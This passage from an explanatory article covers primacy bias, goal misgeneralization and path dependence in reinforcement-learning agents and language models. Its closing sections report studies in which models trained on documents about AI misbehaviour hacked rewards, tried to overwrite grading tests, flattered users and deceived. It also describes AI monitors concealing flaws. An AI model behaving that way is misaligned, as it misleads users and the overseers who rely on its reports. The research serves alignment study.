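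More updates per step also led to greater overestimation, and severe early overestimation took a long time to fade. Voelcker and colleagues then replaced 5 per cent of each training batch with experience generated by a learned model of the environment, using the agent's current preferred actions. Training became stable at high replay ratios without resets. This method addresses the critic's errors about untried actions while keeping nearly all of the old experience.

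### Faults inside the network

In a survey of research on the loss of networks' ability to learn, Klein, Luther and colleagues (2024), in *Plasticity Loss in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, report that researchers have moved away from early overfitting as an explanation. They now concentrate on faults they can measure in a network:

- Dead neurons output zero for every input. In a common type of neuron, the training signal is then also zero, so ordinary updates no longer change the neuron's incoming weights.
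- Weight growth makes the network's errors change more sharply in response to small updates, which can make training unstable.
- Feature collapse leaves the network with similar descriptions of different situations, so it has difficulty giving them different values.

These faults can make exploding values worse. Large errors produce large updates, which enlarge the weights and can push the estimates higher again. Klein and colleagues describe this feedback loop and say it is stronger at high replay ratios and when an agent trains on a small, fixed batch, as in heavy priming.

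They think high replay ratios amplify the loss of learning ability but are probably not its main cause, since agents at ordinary ratios also lose it in Atari games such as Phoenix and Space Invaders. The three faults also don't have to come from early experience, because an agent's changing policy and value targets can produce them later in training. It is often unclear whether a fault causes poor learning or merely accompanies it.

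In one experiment in the survey, Lee and colleagues used an optimiser that made the error of an Atari agent's network change less sharply with its weights. Resets produced higher scores than the optimiser even though they left the error changing more sharply, so sharpness is a plausible but incomplete cause.

Another technique in the survey, called plasticity injection, can show whether an agent has lost its ability to learn. The researcher freezes the last part of the value network, h, and adds two identical copies of a new random part, n:

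Q = h + n − n′

At first the copies cancel out, so every estimate stays the same. The researcher then trains n and leaves h and n′ frozen. If the agent starts to improve, a lost ability to learn was holding it back, because the change affected neither its data nor its estimates. A reset can't show this as clearly, because it also throws away the old estimates.

### Newer tests

Work since 2025 supports parts of both explanations. According to *Value-Based Deep RL Scales Predictably* (2025), overfitting increases with the replay ratio, and smaller batches can counteract it because the agent then sees each step fewer times. This is expected under the original account of the bias.

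Fu, Rybkin and colleagues (2025), by contrast, found in *Compute-Optimal Scaling for Value-Based Deep RL* that larger networks had lower errors on both training data and held-out data. Ordinary overfitting should lower errors on the training data but raise them on held-out data. In small networks, errors on held-out data rose or stopped improving when the batches got larger.

To find the cause, Fu and colleagues trained a second critic to copy the first critic's learning targets without influencing them. When the first critic was small, even a much larger second critic had high errors on held-out data. The errors therefore came mainly from poor targets rather than the size of the network learning them. Fu and colleagues explicitly distinguish this problem from memorising the training data.

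Size also matters in networks that learn from labelled examples. Harwani and Zheng (2026), in *Sequential Pretraining Favors Large Models*, compared networks that trained first on the target data with networks that trained first on other data. Both then went through the same long second stage. They define primacy sensitivity as the gap that remains in the long run:

(final error with other data first) − (final error with target data first)

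In tests where the other data were images with random labels, a large gap remained in small networks after their performance had levelled off. The gap almost disappeared in sufficiently large networks. Language models with 100 million to 1 billion parameters still had a gap when the amount of training data grew with the model. But the networks that started on the target data also saw more of it in total, so the gap reflects both the order of the data and its content. None of these networks chose its own data, so the result may not carry over to agents.

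Falzari and Sabatelli (2025), in *Fisher-Guided Selective Forgetting*, looked for a sign of the primacy bias in SAC's networks by tracking the Fisher information, which measures how sensitive a network's output is to small changes in its weights. On a four-legged walking task, it rose sharply and then fell, which they interpret as early memorisation followed by consolidation. Resets raised the score from about 650 to 780, and adding noise to the weights, guided by the Fisher information, raised it to 850. On a swimming task, they did not find the pattern, and all three methods scored about 350. This suggests that the pattern and the benefit are linked, but comparisons on a few tasks with five seeds each can't show that memorisation caused the difference.

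Researchers have found similar effects in language models. In *Sample-efficient LLM Optimization with Reset Replay*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 3 billion parameters on pairs of better and worse answers to mathematical questions. They updated one version 200 times on a small first batch before training it on the rest of the data. Its mathematical performance had not recovered when the data ran out, so it is unclear whether further training would have closed the gap.

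Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*, use the term more broadly, for a model's reliance on what it learned before reinforcement learning began. In a small test, they trained a network on images in which some classes were common and others rare, then rewarded it for correct answers. The more uneven the classes were in the first stage, the longer the network took to learn the rare ones from reward. They attribute the delay to features that barely changed after the first stage, a different mechanism from exploding value estimates.

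The bias is still a practical problem for people who design agents. *Debiased Model-based Representations for Sample-efficient Continuous Control* (2026) introduces a replay method that favours steps that are both recent and poorly predicted, partly to counteract the bias. *Scaling Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning with Batch and Weight Normalization* (2025) instead uses normalisation to keep training stable at high replay ratios, and notes that nobody yet fully understands why resets work.

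Researchers have firmly established that making many updates on little data harms learning, at least for certain algorithms and tasks. In the control agents studied most closely, memorising early experience is probably not the main cause, because the agents' estimates were wrong even for experience they had seen, and fixing those estimates restored most of their learning. Overfitting may still contribute, and so may faults that build up throughout training. The term "primacy bias" is therefore a better description of when the problem is often worst, early in training, than of its cause.

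### Whether a primed agent has a different goal

These experiments measured agents' reward or prediction accuracy, and primed agents mostly performed worse than unprimed ones. Poor performance, such as a robot running badly, isn't evidence that an agent is competently pursuing a different goal.

Inflated value estimates aren't evidence of a different goal either. Priming can change behaviour by inflating some estimates more than others. But these errors depend on which actions the agent happened not to try, so there is little reason to expect them to produce a consistent goal.

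The closest example of a lasting change in what an agent seeks or avoids comes from research on safe exploration. *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning* (2025) reports that penalties for early accidents can make an agent explore less and remain too cautious. Resetting the agent to overcome this caution led to significantly more failures during training.

Such an agent might be competently avoiding danger, or its caution could be a hot stove effect, in which it avoids safe actions because it has tried them too little. Giving its buffer to a new agent would help tell these explanations apart. If the new agent became equally cautious, the data would probably be responsible. If it learned to act more boldly without having more accidents, the first agent's network would be the more likely cause.

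To show that early experience changed an agent's goal, experimenters would need agents that succeed in training. Suppose robots earn a reward for reaching a red ball, and in ordinary training the balls are the only red objects. One group first trains heavily on blurred images that show colour but not shape, and the other on grey images that show shape but not colour. Each group then gets the other group's images, with the same number of updates, before both train on ordinary images.

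The experimenters would first check that both groups earn nearly full reward, since otherwise a difference in behaviour might only be due to poor learning. They would then put the robots in new rooms with a red cube and a blue ball. If, across many seeds, the first group usually went to the cube and the second to the ball, the order of training would have affected what the robots pursued.

A robot might also reach the cube by accident, so the experimenters would need to measure how well it pursues its apparent goal. They could move the cube, put obstacles in front of it, and compare how often the robot reaches it with how often it reached red balls in training. They could also compare the critic's estimates for approaching each object, which would show whether the preference is present in the value function or only in the policy.

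After giving every robot more ordinary training, researchers would repeat the tests to see whether the difference lasts. They could then reset some robots' networks, keep their buffers, and retrain them until they earned full reward. If the two groups' preferences became the same, the difference must have come from the order in which the original networks learned; if they still differed, it probably came from differences in the experience the robots had collected.

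## Curricula and the goals agents learn under one reward

The robots that train with red balls could learn to seek either balls or red things, because both goals earn full reward in training. The rewards therefore underdetermine the robots' goal. Programmers can influence which goal the robots learn without changing the reward code, by changing the curriculum: which rooms the robots train in and when.

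### The coin at the end of the level

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations of the problem, including the CoinRun experiment mentioned earlier. The agent starts at the left of each level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which gives the only reward, 10. In training, the coin was always beside a wall at the right-hand end. When the experimenters moved it, the agent still dodged the obstacles on its way to the end but generally ignored the coin.

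An agent that ignores the coin will often run into it anyway, so a raw success rate can be misleading. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained this way got the coin in 59.13 per cent of test levels, and a baseline agent got it in 55.50 per cent. That small difference may reflect only the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

Langosco and colleagues also examined the agent's value function, or critic. In 950 images from different stages of the game, the critic's value estimates were much higher near the end of a level than elsewhere, and a visible coin made no discernible difference. They then let the agent walk through the end wall. The critic's estimate was highest just before the wall, but all 114 times the agent reached the wall, it went through and kept moving right. The critic had learned to value the wall while the actor had learned to move right, so anyone predicting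 the agent's path from the value function alone would have been wrong.

The researchers expect agents to learn substitute goals that are simpler than the intended one or that bring reward more often. In one of their mazes, the rewarded object was a yellow diagonal line. When the trained agent later had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line, it chose the gem 89 per cent of the time. Each experiment gave consistent results across several random seeds, so even when the reward fits more than one goal, someone who knows which features a network learns most easily may be able to predict which goal the agent will learn.

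Small changes to the training levels can change the goal an agent learns. When 2 per cent of training levels had randomly placed coins, Langosco and colleagues' agents were much more likely to go for the coin in the test. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) found in *Goal Misgeneralization* that agents trained with the coin anywhere in the last fifth of the level learned to find it anywhere. When Langosco and colleagues placed cheese within a region around one corner of a maze, however, agents kept relying on its location until the region was quite large.

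### Training on one object and then another

These experiments changed which levels the agents saw, whereas Brown and Young's maze experiment, described earlier, varied the sequence of training stages. The objects came in three colours (black, red or blue) and four shapes (cross, diamond, plus or ring), giving 12 combinations.

They first trained 12 agents, one on each object, for 3 million steps. They then trained copies of each agent for another 3 million steps, one copy on each of the eight red or black objects. They left out blue in the second stage because the network receives red and blue in equivalent ways, so the results would have mirrored those for red. This gave 108 agents in total. They trained another 190 on sequences that included a distractor, a second object that earned no reward.

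To measure what the agents had come to prefer, Brown and Young added a new colour and two new shapes, which made 24 objects and 276 possible pairs. They ran each agent 100 times with each pair and recorded which object it reached first, if it reached either. They summarised the results with Elo scores, which chess players use to rank one another. If objects A and B have scores V_A and V_B, the probability that the agent picks A is

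1/(1 + 10^(−(V_A − V_B)/400))

If A leads by 200 points, for example, the agent picks A about 76 per cent of the time. Reaching neither object counted as a third outcome, with a score of 0.

The agents had fairly consistent preferences between objects, although they had only learned to reach one object at a time and nothing in training had required consistency. Brown and Young tested this by fitting the scores to three quarters of the pairs and using them to predict the rest. Excluding near-ties, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent reached more often in 89.7 per cent of cases.

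### Salient features

An agent trained on a red cross could learn to seek red things, crosses, red crosses only, or any object. Brown and Young measured how much the agent valued a feature by averaging the scores of all objects that had it. The agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red things. The agent trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red things and only weakly preferred diamonds.

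Across the 12 single-stage agents, shape generally mattered more than colour. Crosses had the strongest effect on preferences and black had the weakest, perhaps because the maze walls were also black. Earlier researchers had also found that convolutional networks, which are commonly used to process images, tend to favour shape. But the red-diamond agent favoured colour, as did the agent that chose the yellow gem over the red line.

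Training on one feature could also raise or lower the value an agent placed on another feature it had never trained on. Predicting an agent's preferences would therefore require knowing both which object it was rewarded for reaching and how its network processes images.

### How long earlier goals lasted

One agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross. Afterward it valued crosses, but it still preferred blue things and diamonds much more strongly than an agent trained only on the red cross did. Brown and Young found the same pattern across the two-stage agents. To isolate the effect of a feature, they compared agents that had encountered it only in the first stage with agents whose training was the same except that another feature replaced it. The first group valued the feature much more.

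The earlier values therefore lasted through a second stage that was as long as the first. The experiment doesn't show whether they would last through ten such stages, and Brown and Young suggest that much longer training might weaken the influence of both early values and salient features. In the sequences without distractors, the agent never faced a choice between the old and new objects during the second stage, so it never lost any reward by preferring blue diamonds.

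### When reversing the order changed the goal

Brown and Young found that reversing the stages could change an agent's preferences when the two objects shared a feature. If both were red, for example, agents often valued the cross shape much less when the cross came second than when it came first. They saw no strong effect of order when the objects had nothing in common.

They explain this with a model in which an object's value to an agent is the sum of the values of its features. Training on an object raises the values of its features until their sum reaches a target. Suppose the target is 1, all values start at 0, and all features gain value equally fast. An agent trained on a red diamond ends up with 0.5 for red and 0.5 for diamond. If it then trains on a red cross, red already provides half the target, so red and cross each gain only 0.25. Red ends up at 0.75 and cross at 0.25.

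| Training | Red | Cross | Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

The last two agents have trained on the same objects, but one prefers diamonds and the other prefers crosses. Each prefers the shape it saw first, because that shape had to account for more of the reward. Psychologists have found a similar effect in animals, called blocking. If the objects are a blue diamond and a red cross, all four features end up at 0.5 in either order, which fits the finding that order mattered little without a shared feature.

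In the full model, the target comes from an entropy bonus. An agent pursues an object of value v with probability p = 1/(1 + exp(−v)), and training increases p + τh(p), where h(p) is highest when the agent is equally likely to pursue the object or not. As v rises, this quantity changes at the rate

(1 − τv) × p(1 − p)

which is zero when v = 1/τ. The best fit to the agents' behaviour was a τ of about 0.7. This gives a target of 1.43, at which the agent pursues the object about 81 per cent of the time.

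The full model also lets some features gain value faster than others. The fitted strengths were 8.9 for cross, 4.5 for red, 3.5 for diamond and 1.6 for black. If the features are otherwise independent and the target is again 1, an agent that trains on the red cross first values a cross at 0.66, but one that trains on the red diamond first values it at only 0.29.

In the model, old values last because training changes nothing more once the new object's value reaches the target. Diamonds therefore keep their value however long the second stage continues. Adding a diamond as a distractor would lower its value, because the agent would then earn more reward by ignoring it. A real network's weights might still drift during a long second stage, which the model doesn't include.

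### Predicting preferences from training history

Brown and Young fitted their model to all 298 agents and compared it with two simpler versions. One used the stages without their order, and the other used only the last stage. They scored each version by how often it correctly predicted which object an agent would reach more often, again leaving out near-ties.

| Information used | Correct predictions | Correct when runs that reached neither object are excluded |
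|---|---|---|
| All stages, in order | 87.7% | 79.0% |
| All stages, order ignored | 87.1% | 78.6% |
| Last stage only | 77.3% | 71.7% |

Including what an agent had trained on before the last stage improved the model's predictions a great deal, but adding the order hardly helped. The same was true for agents left out of the fitting. For them, the model's average error was 0.153 with the order and 0.155 without it, compared with 0.207 for the last stage alone and 0.368 for guessing that all outcomes were equally likely.

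Including the order of training improved predictions somewhat more in a harder test, in which they fitted the model only to agents with one stage of training and then predicted the preferences of agents with two. The error was 0.185 when the model included the order, 0.202 when it didn't, and 0.264 when it used only the last stage.

These averages understate how much order matters for some agents. Reversing the stages made a substantial difference when the two training objects shared exactly one feature, but this was true for only 40 of the 96 two-stage agents without distractors. Of the rest, 48 trained on two objects with nothing in common and eight trained on the same object twice. Brown and Young also say that their model may not yet fully capture how order works, so including order might improve a better model more.

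### Whether the reward changed between stages

The rewarded object changed between stages, but whether the reward function changed depends on how one writes it. In mazes with a single object, one rule can cover both stages. Under that rule, agents that trained on the same two objects in opposite orders had the same reward function, so their different preferences are direct evidence that the reward code alone does not determine an agent's goals. However, order may not explain the whole difference, because the agents collected their own experience, which may have differed in more than its order.

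If the rule instead names the red diamond in one stage and the red cross in the next, the reward function changes. Mazes with distractors need a rule like this because the code has to specify which of two objects earns the reward. Agents trained on different goals in those mazes therefore show how old values carry over to a new reward function, not what happens when the reward stays fixed. The prediction scores above combine agents trained with and without distractors.

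### Choosing levels by regret

In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) kept the reward fixed. In one of their tasks, a mouse in a maze earns a reward of 1 for reaching the cheese. The cheese is usually in the top-left corner, so a mouse that always goes to the corner does nearly as well as one that looks for cheese. The two goals lead to different behavior only in levels where the cheese is elsewhere.

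Suppose these distinguishing levels make up 1 per cent of training. Since the mouse can earn at most 1 on any level, always going to the corner lowers its average reward per level by at most 0.01. A training program that stops once the agent is within 0.01 of the best possible average may therefore leave it with the wrong goal. Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved a general version of this result. Their proof shows that an agent could learn the wrong goal under such training, but not that it will.

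Abdel Sadek and colleagues compared this approach with training on levels where the agent has high regret, which is the best possible return in a level minus the agent's return. A mouse that always goes to the corner has no regret when the cheese is there, but its regret can be almost 1 when the cheese is elsewhere. A program that selects levels for high regret will therefore keep choosing ones that expose the wrong goal, even if its designers never thought of that goal. The researchers proved that if an agent's regret on the worst mix of levels is within some small amount of the lowest possible, its return on every mix is within the same amount of the best possible.

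In practice, a program has to find such levels and estimate the agent's regret. The researchers tested two methods that each keep a store of 4,096 levels with high estimated regret and train the agent on samples from it. PLR⊥ finds new levels only by drawing them from the original mix. ACCEL also randomly changes levels it has already used, such as by adding or removing walls. In the main experiments, these changes never moved the cheese, so ACCEL could copy and vary distinguishing levels but could not turn an ordinary level into one.

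The researchers estimated regret in two ways. One used a separate program that solved each maze exactly. The other subtracted the agent's recent average return on a level from its best return there so far, which does not require knowing the solution.

With a fixed mix of levels, the mouse kept going to the corner unless distinguishing levels made up about 10 per cent of training. Every regret-based method prevented this with 1 per cent, and some did so with even less. The mice that learned the wrong goal were competent, since they did well in ordinary levels and reached the corner when the cheese was elsewhere.

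The share of distinguishing levels that the fixed mix needed varied by task. In a second task, the cheese lay on a dish in ordinary levels, so the agent could learn to seek the dish instead. The fixed mix worked there when only 1 per cent of levels were distinguishing. In a third, the agent earned rewards for opening chests but could learn to collect more keys than it needed, and the fixed mix again required about 10 per cent. ACCEL with exact regret estimates largely avoided the wrong goal in all three tasks at every nonzero share the researchers tested, down to one level in 100,000.

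Inaccurate estimates of regret can make the method fail. In the task with keys and chests, ACCEL with the approximate estimate did worse than the fixed mix. Distinguishing levels had few chests, so the agent rarely earned a high return there by luck, and the estimate understated how much better the agent could have done.

Selecting levels only because the agent earned little reward in them also failed. In the corner task, the mouse could not reach the cheese in around 80 per cent of these levels, compared with about 18 per cent of ordinary levels. The agents did not learn to perform well even in ordinary levels.

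The method also needs a correct reward in the levels that distinguish the two goals. In Byrnes's example about lying, those are the cases where nobody notices the lie, so the supervisor can't penalise it. Training on these cases more often would not teach the agent to avoid lying.

### The mix of levels and their order

Choosing levels by regret usually raises the share of distinguishing levels. It also changes when the agent trains on them, because the method is less likely to choose a level once the agent has mastered it. The better results could therefore come from the mix of levels, their order or both.

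The fixed-mix experiments show that changing the mix of levels alone can change the goal agents learn. The training program drew levels at random throughout, so raising the share of distinguishing levels from 1 to 10 per cent made them more common without concentrating them in any part of training. The goals therefore differed because the content of the agents' experience changed, not its order.

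Longer training helped a little. In the task with the dish, agents trained on a fixed mix in which 0.1 per cent of levels were distinguishing gradually stopped pursuing the dish after 200 million steps. With smaller shares, agents trained for 1,500 million steps still did worse than agents trained with most regret-based methods for 200 million. Longer training increases the number of distinguishing levels the agent meets, but not their share of the training levels.

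To isolate the effect of order, experimenters could record every level that a regret-based program chose and train new agents on the same levels in shuffled order. If the new agents went to the corner instead of learning to seek cheese, the order must have mattered; otherwise, the mix of levels would explain the improvement. Abdel Sadek and colleagues did not make this comparison in their experiments.

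The simple version of Brown and Young's model suggests that if a mouse first learned to find cheese anywhere, cheese would already have its full value when it later appeared in the corner, so the corner would gain none. If the mouse instead began with cheese in the corner, the cheese and the corner would each get half the value. Later levels with cheese elsewhere would lower the corner's value, however, because a mouse that went there first would waste time or miss the cheese, so the early difference might disappear.

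### How training can replace an early goal

In *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026) observed agents that stopped going to the corner as training went on. The researchers used a simpler version of the cheese task, without inner walls, and kept the reward and the mix of levels the same throughout each run. The cheese was in the corner in some levels and in a random place in the others, and agents earned more for taking faster routes.

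In one typical run, the mouse first learned to move up or left with equal probability, wherever the cheese was. After a long period with little change, it suddenly began to head for the top-left region, passing through the cheese if it could on the way. After another long period, it began to go straight to the cheese. If the researchers had stopped training at the second stage, the mouse would have seemed to have the wrong goal, although the reward favoured the right one.

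Elliott and colleagues explain these sudden changes as a trade-off between regret and complexity. They measure a policy's complexity by its local learning coefficient, λ, which is low if many nearby settings of the network's weights do almost equally well. Across 25 runs, their estimates of λ averaged about 28, 126 and 329 for the three stages.

Their theory describes an idealised learner that weighs up all possible settings of the weights. After n attempts at the task, it favours the kind of policy with the lowest value of

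nG + λ ln n

where G is the policy's average regret. The first term grows faster than the second, so complexity matters most when data are scarce and regret matters most when they are plentiful. A simple policy with regret G₁ and complexity λ₁ gives way to a better but more complex one, with G₂ and λ₂, when

n/ln n = (λ₂ − λ₁)/(G₁ − G₂)

If the estimates are 126 and 329, and heading for the corner earns 0.1 less reward per attempt than going straight to the cheese, the right-hand side is then 2,030 and the change comes after about 20,000 attempts. If the difference were 0.01, the change would take about 250,000 attempts. If the cheese were always in the corner, there would be no difference in reward and the change would never come. In Geodesic's model of equally rewarded actions, the agent's starting preferences settle such a tie.

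This theory could also explain why Abdel Sadek and colleagues' regret-based methods worked. When distinguishing levels are rare, an agent that goes to the corner loses little reward on average, so this simple policy can last for a very long time. Choosing more of those levels increases the lost reward and should make the agent change its policy sooner.

In Elliott and colleagues' account, a later policy can work in a fundamentally different way from an agent's early policy, so the early goal may mostly disappear. The early goal survives if training ends before this change, or if pursuing it never reduces the agent's reward. They contrast this account with the common assumption that training refines the early policy and adds to it.

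Agents could also reach the same goal by different routes. With some settings, agents skipped the second stage and went directly from moving up or left at random to seeking the cheese. An agent's route would not have helped predict its final behaviour in these grids.

In the idealised theory, the order of a fixed set of recorded attempts has no effect, because the learner estimates regret by averaging over all of them. Ordinary training updates the weights one batch at a time, so order may still matter there. Elliott and colleagues say the exact relationship between the two kinds of learning is still unknown. Their main theorem also requires that no attempt can earn more than the best expected return from its starting position, which rules out many tasks that involve luck.

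The experiments covered one small task, and the researchers identified each stage from the mouse's behaviour in all 14,520 possible arrangements of mouse and cheese. Training could include any of these arrangements, so a leftover attraction to the corner that appeared only in a different kind of maze would not have affected the classification.

The early goals that disappeared in these experiments reduced the agents' reward, since a mouse that headed for the corner reached the cheese more slowly or missed it. Brown and Young's agents kept their liking for blue diamonds through a second stage in which it did not reduce their reward. This difference could explain why early goals survived in one experiment and not in the other, although the tasks and training methods also differed. Experimenters could test this explanation by first training agents in mazes where every red cross is next to a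 blue diamond, so that they develop a liking for blue diamonds, and then in mazes where the two are apart. In the second stage, a control group would get the same amount of training with the cross alone. Agents would be rewarded only for reaching the cross in both stages, so the reward function would stay the same.

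## Whether a language model's earlier training survives later reinforcement learning

Language models allow a larger test of whether early dispositions survive when they don't reduce reward, because developers train them in stages. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next word in a huge collection of text. In supervised fine-tuning, it learns to imitate example answers. Reinforcement learning usually comes last and rewards answers that are correct or that people prefer. Experimenters can give copies of a model different early training, train them all with the same reward, and see which differences last.

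A language model is a policy that assigns a probability to every possible next word or piece of a word, given the text so far. It usually has no value function when people use it. PPO learns one during training, but developers then discard it. GRPO, another common algorithm, doesn't learn one and instead compares several answers to the same question, as RLOO does. These experiments therefore can't show what would happen to the value estimates of an agent like the one Byrnes describes.

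Unlike that agent, a language model begins reinforcement learning with many habits copied from text, and its weights normally stop changing before people use it. The results are most relevant to whether rewards remove dispositions an agent already has, and less relevant to how dispositions first form. Because the models' early training differed in content, the results also concern path dependence in general, not the effect of order.

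### Two policies in one model

Barzdukas and colleagues built a model whose early training determined how a later reward would affect it. They started with Gemma 3 1B Instruct, a small language model from Google, and 375 multiple-choice science questions. Each question appeared under two labels, "Distribution: A" and "Distribution: B", with answers from two invented characters.

| Character | Under label A | Under label B |
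|---|---|---|
| Alice | Answers correctly | Refuses |
| Bob | Refuses | Answers correctly |

The model learned to imitate the resulting 1,500 transcripts, in which every answer begins "I am Alice" or "I am Bob". It became a mixture of two policies, using each name about half the time under either label and then mostly behaving as the named character would.

The researchers then applied reinforcement learning to 480 questions, all with label A. They rewarded the model for correct answers, not for the name it used. Only Alice's answers could be correct, so the model soon began nearly every answer as Alice. Its accuracy under label A rose from 40 to 63 per cent, close to the original model's 65 per cent. Under label B, its accuracy fell from 40 per cent to 0.

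The same questions appeared under both labels, so the model had not forgotten how to answer them. Rewards under label A made the name Alice more likely under both labels, and earlier training had associated that name with refusing under label B. Reinforcement learning included no questions with label B, so it did not weaken this association. When the researchers rewarded correct answers under label B instead, the model adopted the name Bob and its accuracy under label A fell to 0.

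The result held for three other models. In the largest, with 27 billion parameters, accuracy rose from 46 to 92 per cent under the rewarded label and fell from 44 per cent to 0 under the other. The result also held in a version without labels, where Alice answered science questions and refused reading-comprehension questions, and Bob did the reverse. Rewarding only reading comprehension reduced accuracy on science from 36.5 per cent to 0.

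Barzdukas and colleagues also replaced the names with languages. One policy reasoned in English and answered only under label A, while the other reasoned in Chinese and answered only under label B. After training with rewards under label B, the model reasoned in Chinese on 95 per cent of label A questions, up from 40 per cent. Its accuracy on those questions fell from 55 to 11 per cent. The reward depended only on the final answer, so the language changed because the earlier training had linked it to the answers.

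These models are deliberately artificial, so we can't infer from them how often ordinary training creates such links. But they show that knowing the reward and the rewarded questions may not be enough to predict a model's behaviour elsewhere. A copy of Gemma with no earlier training about Alice or Bob would presumably have kept answering under both labels.

### When two policies earn the same reward

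In another experiment, Barzdukas and colleagues labelled each question with a year and trained a model to imitate three policies. Each policy answered questions up to its own cutoff year and refused later ones.

| Policy | Years it answers | Share of the imitated transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| Cutoff-2024 | 2024 | 80% |
| Cutoff-2025 | 2024 and 2025 | 15% |
| Cutoff-2026 | 2024 to 2026 | 5% |

The first stage of reinforcement learning rewarded correct answers to questions from 2025. Cutoff-2025 and Cutoff-2026 do equally well on these questions, but Cutoff-2025 had three times as many examples in the imitated data. After this stage, the model followed Cutoff-2025 in 81 per cent of cases and Cutoff-2026 in at most 19 per cent, a ratio of at least 4.3 to 1. The softmax model of equally rewarded actions predicts roughly this result, because in that model the more common action extends its lead.

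The next stage of training rewarded correct answers to questions from 2026, which only the Cutoff-2026 policy answers. That policy's share rose to 96 per cent. Cutoff-2025 had kept its early advantage while the two policies earned the same reward, but lost it when Cutoff-2026 earned more.

Neither training stage included questions from 2027, which all three policies refuse, and the model never answered one correctly. Two rounds of training on the latest year's questions did not teach it to answer the next year's correctly. Barzdukas and colleagues see this as a warning to developers who plan to keep a model well behaved by regularly training it on recent tasks.

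### Documents about how AI behaves

A model's early training data can also describe behaviour without demonstrating it. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) reports an experiment with stories and articles about AI systems that face a temptation. In one document, an AI monitor chooses to be honest, and in another, an AI monitor keeps quiet about a security flaw. The researchers added these documents in midtraining, which comes between pretraining and the later stages.

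One experiment compared three versions of a model similar to o4-mini, a small OpenAI reasoning model from 2025. The first trained on 230,000 documents in which an AI behaves well, the second trained on 230,000 in which an AI behaves badly, and the third skipped this stage. All three then went through the same supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and reasoning questions. None had safety training, and all three ended up with similar abilities.

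How much of the difference remained depended on the test:

- On multiple-choice questions about similar fictional scenarios, the model that had read about good behaviour chose the best actions and the one that had read about bad behaviour chose the worst. The gap was smaller on questions drawn from an AI safety textbook.
- In five of seven chat tests, those two models scored about the same. The model with the good examples did better on a blackmail test, and the model with the bad examples did better on a test of concern for people's well-being.
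- On tasks where the models acted as agents, such as impossible coding problems that invite cheating, the average scores of all three did not differ significantly.

OpenAI concludes that further reinforcement learning had a stronger effect than the documents on scenarios unlike those in the documents. But the documents may have affected only similar scenarios to begin with, leaving little for later training to remove. The gap on similar questions survived the same training, so reinforcement learning did not erase everything the models had learned from the documents. Rewarding correct mathematics and code would also not obviously change how the models judged a fictional AI's choices.

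Both sets of documents sometimes improved behaviour. On every chat test, the two models trained on them did at least as well as the model that was not. OpenAI suggests that training on documents about misbehaviour of any kind may help a model learn to avoid it later, but has no firm explanation. It also notes that using more documents, or introducing them earlier, might have had a longer-lasting effect.

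Hu, Wright and colleagues, in *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking* (2025), varied the later training as well. They trained Anthropic models on documents stating either that Claude, the company's AI model, always hacks its reward when it can or that it never does. The documents contained no examples of hacking. Before any reinforcement learning, two of the models hacked at these rates on tasks that invited it:

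| Model | No documents | "Always hacks" | "Never hacks" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest in one series | 4.7% | 9.1% | 3.5% |
| Haiku | 4.1% | 7.2% | 2.9% |

Haiku then went through several kinds of further training. The effects of the documents remained when this training rewarded only correct formatting. The version trained on documents about constant hacking tried to overwrite the tests that graded its code in 0.09 per cent of cases, compared with 0.02 per cent for the version without documents. It also flattered users' political views more often and was more deceptive.

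More realistic training removed most of these effects. Some versions learned from examples of good answers, and others from rewards for being helpful, honest and harmless. Attempts to overwrite tests fell to zero or statistically close to it. The rise in deception also disappeared, except under one reinforcement learning method, which left deceptive reasoning at 1.5 per cent, compared with 0.1 per cent without the documents. Small differences in milder forms of hacking often remained.

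The format reward was the same for honest and deceptive answers, whereas a reward for honesty was not, which probably explains much of the contrast. Hu and colleagues also found that the documents' effects lasted better through reinforcement learning than through supervised training. They attribute this to the model training on its own answers in reinforcement learning, since the documents have already influenced those answers.

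An effect of earlier training can also persist in a model when its behaviour no longer shows it. In a further experiment by Hu and colleagues, after supervised training, all the models reasoned very little about how to get reward. The researchers then trained them in an environment that rewarded both proper solutions and hacks. All the models began to hack more, but those trained earlier on documents about constant hacking reasoned about reward much more often than the rest. Tests run before this last stage would have suggested that the early documents had almost no effect.

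### Which stage sets a model's opinions

In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) studied when models acquire the opinions they express. They saved copies of four models throughout their later training and asked each copy 550 questions on 11 topics, such as whether to stop immigration. Another model, GPT-4o, judged whether each answer was supportive of, opposed to or neutral on the topic.

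Supervised fine-tuning changed the models' stances quickly, and the direction depended on the data. WildChat, a collection of real conversations with a chatbot, contains mostly neutral answers. Training a Llama model with 3 billion parameters on it made the model 38 percentage points more likely to be neutral on immigration, and most of that change came in the first tenth of training. Alpaca, a set of artificial instructions and answers, is mostly supportive. Training the same model on Alpaca barely changed how likely it was to be neutral but made it 15 points more likely to support immigration.

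The next stage, preference optimisation, taught the models to favour the better of two answers. Bhatia and colleagues used two popular datasets and three algorithms, of which only PPO is reinforcement learning in the usual sense. They conclude that this stage had little effect on the stances the models learned in fine-tuning. Most of their results fit that conclusion, but support for action on climate change rose by 20 points with PPO and by 27 with SimPO.

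In these datasets, the better and worse answers usually differ in style, not opinion, so the training provided little signal to change the models' stances. Bhatia and colleagues therefore wrote a dataset in which one answer to each question supported a position and the other opposed it. DPO, an algorithm that learns directly from such pairs, raised a model's support for immigration by 53 points when the supportive answers counted as better, but moved the model only part of the way towards the opposing answers when those counted as better.

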